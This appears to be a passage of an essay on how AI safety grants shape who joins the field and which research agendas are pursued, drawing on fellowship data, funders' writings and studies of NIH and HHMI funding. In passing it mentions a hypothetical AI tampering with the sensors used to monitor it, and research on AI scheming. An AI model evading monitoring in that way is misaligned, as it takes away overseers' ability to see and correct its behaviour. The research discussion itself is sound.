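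There is less evidence about women, apart from Hobbhahn's anecdotal impression that uncertain grants deter more of them. Coefficient Giving especially encourages women and people of colour to apply, but this doesn't show who gets the money. A funder can locate the problem by comparing its applicants with its recipients. If women make up 20% of both, selection probably isn't the main obstacle, and the funder should find out why so few apply. If they make up 40% of applicants and 20% of recipients, it should examine how it chooses. The same check works for country, seniority and ties to effective altruism, as long as the funder asks about them on the application form.

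### When recipients build more capable AI

The most serious objection is that some of the money may increase the risks it is meant to reduce. A stipend can pay someone to learn how advanced models work, meet employees of AI companies and publish a good paper. That person may then take a job in capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more powerful. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would consider this harmful, even if the recipient entered the field for good reasons.

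Kidd has replied that MATS alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by eight to one. At that ratio, the programme does harm overall only if one more capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much damage as one more safety researcher does good. Kidd estimates that one new safety researcher of average ability would offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though he doesn't think ten is an unreasonable figure.

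The argument depends on safety research being a much smaller field than capabilities research. One commenter imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers, 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme that adds 500 to each group, which improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But the risk may depend more on how quickly AI companies advance than on the ratio, and in this example the programme gives those companies 500 more researchers.

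The eight-to-one figure also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. MATS found that some alumni on safety teams at the leading companies described their work as both safety and capabilities. Kidd notes that people in the field seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers that people prefer, has been good or bad for safety. Such training can make a model both better behaved and easier to sell, but a count by job title would put everyone who works on it in a single category.

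Small changes in the count can change the ratio a lot. In the 2024 survey, about 35 respondents worked on alignment or control and one worked on capabilities. Two more alumni who chose capabilities replied too late to be counted. Including them would lower the ratio from about 35:1 to about 12:1, though MATS considers that misleading because other alumni also replied late. Kidd's less favorable figure is probably more reliable because it comes from data that follows alumni over time.

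Even an accurate ratio only shows where alumni went, but a funder needs to know what the programme changed. For example, suppose that eight of nine alumni work on safety and one works on capabilities. If six of the nine would have worked on safety without MATS and none on capabilities, the programme added two safety researchers and one capabilities researcher. If six would have worked on safety and three on capabilities, it added two people to safety and took two away from capabilities. The ratio is eight to one in both cases, but the second result is far better.

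Counting people also treats everyone as equally influential. Another commenter on Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people to think about the risks of AI. The commenter thought that if those companies count as a result, the efforts have probably done more harm than good so far. Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits as broadly too, including a public record of people who worried about the problem early and tried to solve it. Bergal accepts that recruitment can do harm, for instance by empowering the wrong people, but believes the good has probably outweighed it.

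Habryka also thinks some recruitment is predictably good and some predictably bad. His rough test is whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that test, a grant to study AI policy or test models independently carries less risk than one that mainly prepares people for jobs at AI companies. A funder could ask applicants which jobs they would accept afterwards and which they would refuse. Two years later, it could record what they are doing and count safety work at AI companies separately.

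## Judging whether the money steers research agendas

Grants can affect whether researchers join the field and also their research agendas, which are the problems and methods that a researcher or group chooses to pursue. Every funder steers agendas, because money spent on one project can't go to another. A more serious charge is that the money distorts agendas, meaning that it draws people away from what they would study if everyone judged the options on their merits.

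Suppose a mathematician thinks theory is the most useful work she could do, but takes a grant to test commercial models because the funder prefers that. The funder has steered her, but it has distorted her agenda only if theory was the better choice, and experienced researchers disagree about that. So anyone who accuses funders of distortion also has to defend a view of which research matters.

The merits of a project also depend on what other people are already doing. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd of MATS explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, which supports speculative research on intelligent behaviour. He thought MATS had the better mix of projects, about half basic research and half applied. But MATS and the AI companies already covered such work, so it made sense for PIBBSS to back ideas they neglected. A fund may ignore a topic because others already pay for it, so outsiders have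 to look at the balance across the whole field.

Funders can change the balance between theoretical and experimental work without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose 50 theorists and 50 experimenters have one-year grants, and each year a fund renews 80% of the experimenters, who have results to show, and 40% of the theorists. After one round, 40 experimenters and 20 theorists remain. After two, 32 experimenters and eight theorists remain, so experimenters have gone from half of the group to four-fifths. Interviews might not reveal the fund's influence, because all 40 remaining researchers could truthfully say they had chosen their own topic.

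### How funders steer

Published lists of wanted topics are the easiest form of steering to see. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's page *The case for independent AI safety funding*, the companies' AI Safety Fund focused mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities and on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). That focus gave theorists little reason to apply. But a list can also attract researchers from other fields. The topics that OpenAI mentions for the Alignment Project include game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, and some specialists in those subjects may never have considered working on alignment.

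The size of a grant can also steer researchers, even if nobody intends it, because a fund that makes only small grants will favour cheap methods. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, though that figure almost certainly excludes the researcher's living costs, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. The LTFF's average grant of about $42,000 would have paid for many small computer experiments, but only about a fifth of a $200,000 study with human participants.

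Evaluators' tastes matter most in fellowships. Kidd writes that MATS picks fellows to fit established mentors' preferences, not for their original research ideas. PIBBSS's research director said that selection for one of its programmes similarly follows his and his colleagues' tastes, because they do the supervising. PIBBSS wants more variety in its summer fellowship, so a committee helps with selection and the mentors make the final decisions. Making sure that somebody can supervise the work is sensible, but it means that a topic without a mentor gets no fellows.

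Busy evaluators may also rely on one another's judgements. A former LTFF manager, commenting on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, said that unfamiliar ideas about how to reduce risk took especially long to assess, and that managers were more likely to lean on Open Philanthropy's view of the person or organisation. An applicant whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could therefore be judged on the same opinion again at a seemingly independent fund.

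Applicants also try to guess what funders like. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, described why academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out in detail how a neural network produces its answers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes them: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work on the subject, a setback for anyone who chose it because it seemed a secure choice.

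Guesses of this kind can leave everyone worse off. Kidd, a funder, worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this would be a mistake, though it might bring in more money, and wanted PIBBSS to "embrace the weird". If PIBBSS had been trying to please funders, it would have been giving up the unusual work he wanted to fund.

Renewals favour work that produces something quickly. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to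 another subject. Bob has small but visible results, so he carries on and his funder keeps paying. Wentworth doesn't think Bob has helped with any problem that is likely to matter, but a funder can see Bob's results much more easily than it can measure whether they help.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how the biologist Mario Capecchi applied in 1980 for funding for three projects from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on his earlier work, and strongly advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third. He later wrote that the NIH would have ended his funding if he had not had strong results in time for the renewal. He had them within four years, and the reviewers told him they were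 glad he had ignored their advice. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. The three economists suspect that Capecchi is atypical. We hear less about scientists who took such advice, or who ignored it and failed.

Limited access to computing power and models further narrows the topics independent researchers can choose. OpenAI accepts that they often struggle to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that work can feel less relevant without such access. But access also varies within the companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do, according to the same article. Part of the pressure to join a company may therefore come from overestimating the access its staff have.

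A researcher who hopes to be hired by an AI company also has to think about what the company wants. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that colleagues avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Independent researchers don't face that review, but those who want to work there may avoid the same topics. A six-month stipend can free researchers from an employer, but they will need a job when it ends, so the job market also puts pressure on them. Kidd writes that there is little demand for "connectors", people who link theory with experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. He thinks it would take 12 to 24 months to train them properly, far longer than a fellowship lasts.

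### The case that the field has drifted

Wentworth compares AI safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He thinks most of the field works on problems that are easy to make progress on and neglects those that could decide whether humanity survives. His main explanation is an imaginary case involving two people, Alice and Bob. In a second imaginary case, the head of an AI company wants to keep building more powerful systems and consults two safety thinkers. One thinker's views rule this out, but the other's might just allow it. The company adopts a version of the more convenient theory, and its safety staff then work within it.

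Wentworth also thinks people flinch from hard problems. Another of his invented researchers, Carol, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She can't see where to start, so she goes back to something easier. Her friends treat the easier work as useful, and she never has to explain why it would help.

If this is right, longer grants won't be enough, because Carol could flinch for two years as easily as for six months. Wentworth would instead recruit different people. He blames the field's reliance on effective altruist student groups, which mostly bring in fairly typical science undergraduates. He thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the ability of a physics PhD, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself and says the skills matter more than the credential. He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from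 the existing field, so that they don't pick up its habits.

The essay has a large gap as evidence of distortion, because Wentworth assumes that most alignment research is misdirected and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also admits that funders would select for easy problems in the way he describes even if those were the right problems. A hostile reviewer argued that much of what he criticises is correct "prioritization by tractability", since it is often better to work on something else when nobody knows how to begin on a problem. Another reviewer found the streetlight account insightful but thought researchers could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the final problem.

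Even people close to Wentworth's approach disagree with him. One of the organisers of ILIAD, a conference he praises for attracting people who work on the hard problems, called research on debate vitally important. Wentworth gave Bob that topic as an example of wasted effort. But these objections don't refute his account of how selection works, which requires only that funders can see results more easily than value. That is almost certainly true of small funds whose managers have a few hours for each application.

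### A closed community, and who defines safety

Other critics focus on the people who produce the research and their shared beliefs. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the field's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these form a single community in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. They ask readers to imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads about existential risk, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and only later notices how much influence the community has gained over companies, universities and governments. In their account, FTX's money helped the community grow, and the community survived FTX's collapse.

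*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws three worries from this study: that the community may become a monoculture, that it relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has too much influence on policy. It proposes that researchers publish enough of their materials for outsiders to check their claims. A funder could easily make this a condition of a grant, with exceptions for dangerous results. The condition wouldn't make research topics more varied, but it would help people outside the field tell when a topic had been a waste of time.

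Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain how the community holds together, and they do this better than they show that funding distorts research agendas. To show that funding had changed what anyone studied, they would have needed some idea of what the same people would have studied without it.

Transformer gives a more specific example of what could go wrong, citing researchers who compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape language research of 50 years ago. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from a tight-knit community wrote most of the papers that claim to find scheming, and warned that worried researchers may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Such misreadings would affect the field's conclusions as well as its topics. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI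 safety work, which therefore also funds some of the criticism of the field's insularity.

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson make a broader objection in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They argue that the prevailing technical agenda can't answer some critical questions, and that the dangers of advanced AI can be limited only by a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. If they are right, much of the distortion happens before anyone applies for a grant. A fund could treat every technical proposal fairly and still leave out the most important research, because its managers never thought of that research as AI safety. *The siren song of AI safety*, an article on Tech Policy Press, takes up the related idea that AI safety is more a community than a concept, with enough money and connections to set the terms of debate.

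*Studying People to Study AI* offers some recent support for this. It gives the Alignment Project and an earlier OpenAI grant scheme as examples of funding that went mainly to technical work, and criticises the fellowships for their "methodological insularity". The point fits those schemes better than the field as a whole. The Transformative AI Fund and Coefficient Giving's career-transition programme both support work on governance, and the Alignment Project has funded economists. However, an economist who builds a mathematical model of AI users isn't observing real ones, and the small grants that independent researchers usually get would rarely pay for such observation.

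### Research and advocacy

Some critics think funders support too much research of any kind. The former head of a small advocacy organisation in Washington argued in a series of forum posts that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and that governments have plenty of good proposals but few people to turn them into laws. The same critic counted four people with an academic style of thinking for every advocate on the main funders' grantmaking teams. Grantmakers may favour research because they understand it better and know the people who do it.

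The critic proposes a written scoring system. For five years the critic helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants knew beforehand how many points they could win for each result. AI safety funders mostly don't work like this, so applicants have to guess. A funder who has to write down how much an advocacy campaign is worth compared with a research paper may notice a preference that would otherwise stay hidden.

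The critic's own organisation needed money from these funders, so the criticism is partly a disappointed applicant's complaint. Charity law may also explain some of the imbalance, because it made it difficult for the LTFF to fund work close to advocacy. If the law is the main obstacle, hiring more advocates as grantmakers would help less than finding donors who can give without going through a charity.

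Scoring systems also steer people, because points are easiest to award for countable things, such as meetings with officials or published papers. Wentworth's Bob would score well and Alice badly. A funder can reduce the problem by giving points for how clearly an applicant explains what went wrong, and by letting evaluators overrule the total if they write down why, as the critic also recommends. For a stipend of $20,000, a one-page list of criteria is probably enough.

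### How independent money can widen the field

Defenders of stipends mainly reply that the alternatives steer people too. A doctoral student has to please a supervisor and publish papers. A company researcher has to get the communications staff's approval. A stipend without a fixed topic removes both constraints, at least while the money lasts. Wentworth's grants and the LTFF's support for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work are examples. Funders who wanted only quick experimental results would probably not have paid for either.

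These examples don't show how often funds support strange agendas. Both researchers were good at explaining their ideas in public and had people to vouch for them. An unknown person with an equally strange agenda would have had a much harder time getting money from the same funds.

Another reply is that a researcher needs only one funder to say yes. Suppose five evaluators each have a 10% chance of liking an unusual project. If their tastes are independent and any of them can fund it alone, the project has about a 41% chance of getting money. If all five always agree with each other, the chance is only 10%. If their tastes are independent but at least three must approve, the chance falls below 1%. So a committee of very different people may still fund only conventional projects if it requires a majority.

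Regranting and the S-Process come closer to the 41% case, because a single enthusiast can often get a project funded. When the two panels in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round disagreed sharply about PIBBSS, one panel's doubts didn't stop the organisation from getting funded. At the LTFF, most applications went to only one manager, so most applicants had only one chance to find an enthusiast there. Much of the field's money also comes from the same few donors, and evaluators who share friends and forums are unlikely to have independent tastes.

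Kidd's grant to PIBBSS is a good example of a funder deliberately correcting a bias. He wrote that large funders had been moving away from interpretability and from agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. He didn't think he could evaluate speculative basic research, so he gave the money to people he thought could. But he gave only the minimum PIBBSS had asked for, and said the grant would make little difference because PIBBSS already had a large budget.

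PIBBSS's answer shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether money has distorted a research agenda. Nora Ammann, who had led the organisation until that summer, said she had not been entirely happy with its research after the first two years. She had seen intriguing theories come to nothing because nobody could test them. She therefore wanted about 10% to 15% of the fellows to do experimental work with AI models, and would have started to worry above 20%. A PIBBSS mentor who works on interpretability suggested a similar share and thought theorists and experimenters learned a lot from each other.

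Kidd saw a possible drift towards what funders like, while Ammann described a lesson from experience, though both could be true. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, asked whether PIBBSS would still take someone like Darwin, whose work did not depend on quick experimental feedback. The research director thought it would, partly because the summer fellowship was meant to take a wider range of people. An outsider could test this by checking whether anyone in recent cohorts had spent a year on an idea without running an experiment.

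### Money from AI companies

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, about a fifth of the scheme's budget and enough for about 12 of its 60 projects at the average size. OpenAI wrote that the money let the scheme fund more already vetted projects in that round, which left OpenAI little opportunity to choose topics. It also said it wanted outsiders to develop theories and exploratory ideas that might not fit any company's plans, in case today's methods stop working as AI advances.

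That is a good reason to pay for independent research, and some of the critics would agree. But OpenAI also says the companies are in a "unique position" to do work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute. If everyone accepts this division of labour, independent researchers will work on theory while the companies study their own most advanced systems, where they have the most reason to hope for reassuring results.

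Anthropic's fellowship gives the company more direct influence, since its employees act as the mentors. This isn't hidden, and a fellow who wants to learn how Anthropic does safety research will probably welcome it. But the pay is the highest of any major fellowship, so it may attract people who would otherwise have pursued their own ideas on a smaller stipend. A fellow who discovers something embarrassing about a company's models may also hesitate to disclose it if that company might hire them.

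ARM Fund argues that the field needs funders independent of the AI companies. Companies have a reason to prefer safety measures that also help them make money and to play down risks that would put off customers. Outside researchers may feel freer to say that a company is acting irresponsibly. The fund also thinks companies neglect research on alignment theory and the inner workings of small models, and that some methods from non-profits and universities later spread to the companies. ARM Fund made this case while raising money, but that doesn't affect whether its argument about incentives is sound.

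Independence from a company is also a matter of degree. If Anthropic's employees finance a new fund with their shares, Anthropic won't choose the fund's grants, but the donors' wealth will still rise and fall with the company's value, and the grantmakers will know that. Such a fund could publish how much of its money comes from people with a stake in an AI company, and let someone without such a stake decide whether to fund research that criticises AI companies.

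Safety research can also serve companies that have not paid for it. *What just happened?* blames what it calls "pragmatic alignment" for helping the three leading AI companies advance quickly in the name of safety. On this view, a philanthropic grant for practical research on today's models could do harm even if the funder has no ties to any company. Those who think such research has made AI models safer will disagree. A small funder can't settle the dispute, but it can ask applicants which companies would use their results and what for.

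Philanthropists can also look at what AI companies already research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts companies' safety papers by approach and considers which approaches they are likely to pursue in future. According to the paper, funders considering a topic with few company papers should also ask whether the approach is promising, whether it could do harm and who is best placed to do it. If a topic passes those tests and companies are ignoring it, a stipend will probably add more there than in an area where companies already employ dozens of people.

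### What other sciences found

Economists have measured how hard it is to move established scientists to new topics. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied NIH competitions that each set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists who had submitted equally good proposals but had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years.

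Myers also looked at which scientists entered competitions that would have taken them away from their earlier work. From this he estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million in funding, nearly a hundred times the average LTFF grant, to change the content of their research by 30%. In *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), he added that targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

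It probably takes far less money to get an independent AI safety researcher to change topics than it would for the scientists Myers studied. Those scientists had years of specialised training, and most would have had to redirect a laboratory. A programmer who recently took up AI safety has much less to lose by switching from one kind of experiment to another, and a stipend may be their whole income. Funders are therefore likely to steer newcomers the most, while experienced researchers either keep their agenda or stop applying. This is another reason to worry about what kind of work a beginner's first grant rewards.

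Myers was surprised to find almost no funding anywhere for scientists to change research direction. Funders paid for results, so scientists could get stuck in topics that were easy to fund. AI safety does better because it has career-transition grants, but these mainly help people enter the field. Someone who has spent three years on interpretability and now thinks it is a dead end has fewer places to ask for six months of funding to learn something else. A small fund could offer a few such grants quite cheaply.

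The terms of a grant can also affect what people study. Azoulay and colleagues compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit, with similar biologists on NIH grants. HHMI chooses people instead of projects and lets them change direction. It appoints them for five years, usually renews them at least once, and is lenient at the first review. Those it drops get two more years of funding while they seek other support. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a defined project and is hard to renew after a failure.

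| After appointment, compared with similar scientists | HHMI investigators |
|---|---|
| All publications | 39% more |
| Publications among the 1% most cited | 96% more |
| Publications that did worse than the scientist's own least-cited earlier paper | 35% more |

The HHMI scientists seem to have taken bigger risks. They also had more failures (last row), which would be hard to explain if HHMI had merely picked people who were about to become famous. Their papers used newer keywords, and a wider range of journals cited them.

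However, HHMI didn't choose people at random. The comparison group had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, but HHMI may still have seen strengths in its investigators that the economists couldn't measure. Its investigators may also have had more money. They were already outstanding scientists with university posts, who published 29 papers on average in their first five years, so five years of freedom might not do the same for a recent graduate working alone.

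A funder of stipends can still learn from the details of HHMI's programme. Its investigators have freedom to fail, but they get more feedback than NIH grantees, including annual meetings with other investigators and a detailed review by leading scientists. They submit only five papers for renewal, which removes the incentive to publish many small results. A fund could similarly ask for a researcher's best piece of work and an account of their most useful failure. This could encourage new ideas without the fund having to guess which ones will succeed.

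### The missing count

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety grants by topic and funder for 2025 or 2026. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* comes closest, but it covers companies, not funders. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the content of AI ethics and AI safety research, but states that it does not account for the influence of private funding.

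Without a count, even well-informed people give accounts that are hard to reconcile. Kidd wrote in 2024 that large funders were moving away from interpretability. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed a surge of interest in it on Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". They may be thinking of different years, different funders or different kinds of interpretability. Someone with the grant records could probably find out in a few days.

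Much of the data exists, since EA Funds and Manifund publish their grants and a researcher could sort them by topic. But the records are incomplete. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, 11% of the money that the LTFF recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants it didn't report publicly. These grants are unlikely to be a random sample, because people working on sensitive subjects have more reason to ask for privacy.

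A list of grants would also leave out rejected applicants. A hypothetical fund might receive 200 applications and ask outside reviewers, who don't know its decisions, to mark the good ones.

| | Theory | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 50 | 150 |
| Grants | 5 | 45 |
| Share of applications funded | 10% | 30% |
| Applications that outside reviewers rated good | 20 | 60 |
| Good applications funded | 4 | 36 |
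| Share of good applications funded | 20% | 60% |

The public database would show only that 90% of the grants went to experiments. Three-quarters of the applications were for experiments, so the fund's choices explain only part of the imbalance. The reviewers thought 40% of the experiment applications and 40% of the theory applications were good, and the fund was three times as likely to support a good experiment as a good theory project. If the reviewers were right, the fund's managers prefer experiments for some reason other than quality. They may have a defensible reason, such as knowing that another funder supports theory, but they should be able to say what it is.

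Finding out whether applicants hide what they really want to study would take another kind of data. A fund could ask them to describe the project they would choose if the money came with no conditions, and have someone outside the fund keep the answers sealed until after the decision. If most people describe the project they applied with, guessing what the fund wants isn't doing much harm. If a third describe something else, the fund is missing ideas it might have liked. The fund could then compare applicants just above and below the funding line, as some evaluators of talent programmes have suggested, to see whether a grant changes what people study a year or two later.

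None of this would establish which topics deserve the money. To find out, several funders could show the same anonymous proposals to two panels with opposing views on AI safety. One panel would share Wentworth's view, and the other would prefer practical experiments. The panels would disagree about many proposals, and the funders would learn little from those. But if both panels rated a proposal highly and no funder had supported anything like it, the funders would have good evidence that they were neglecting something important.
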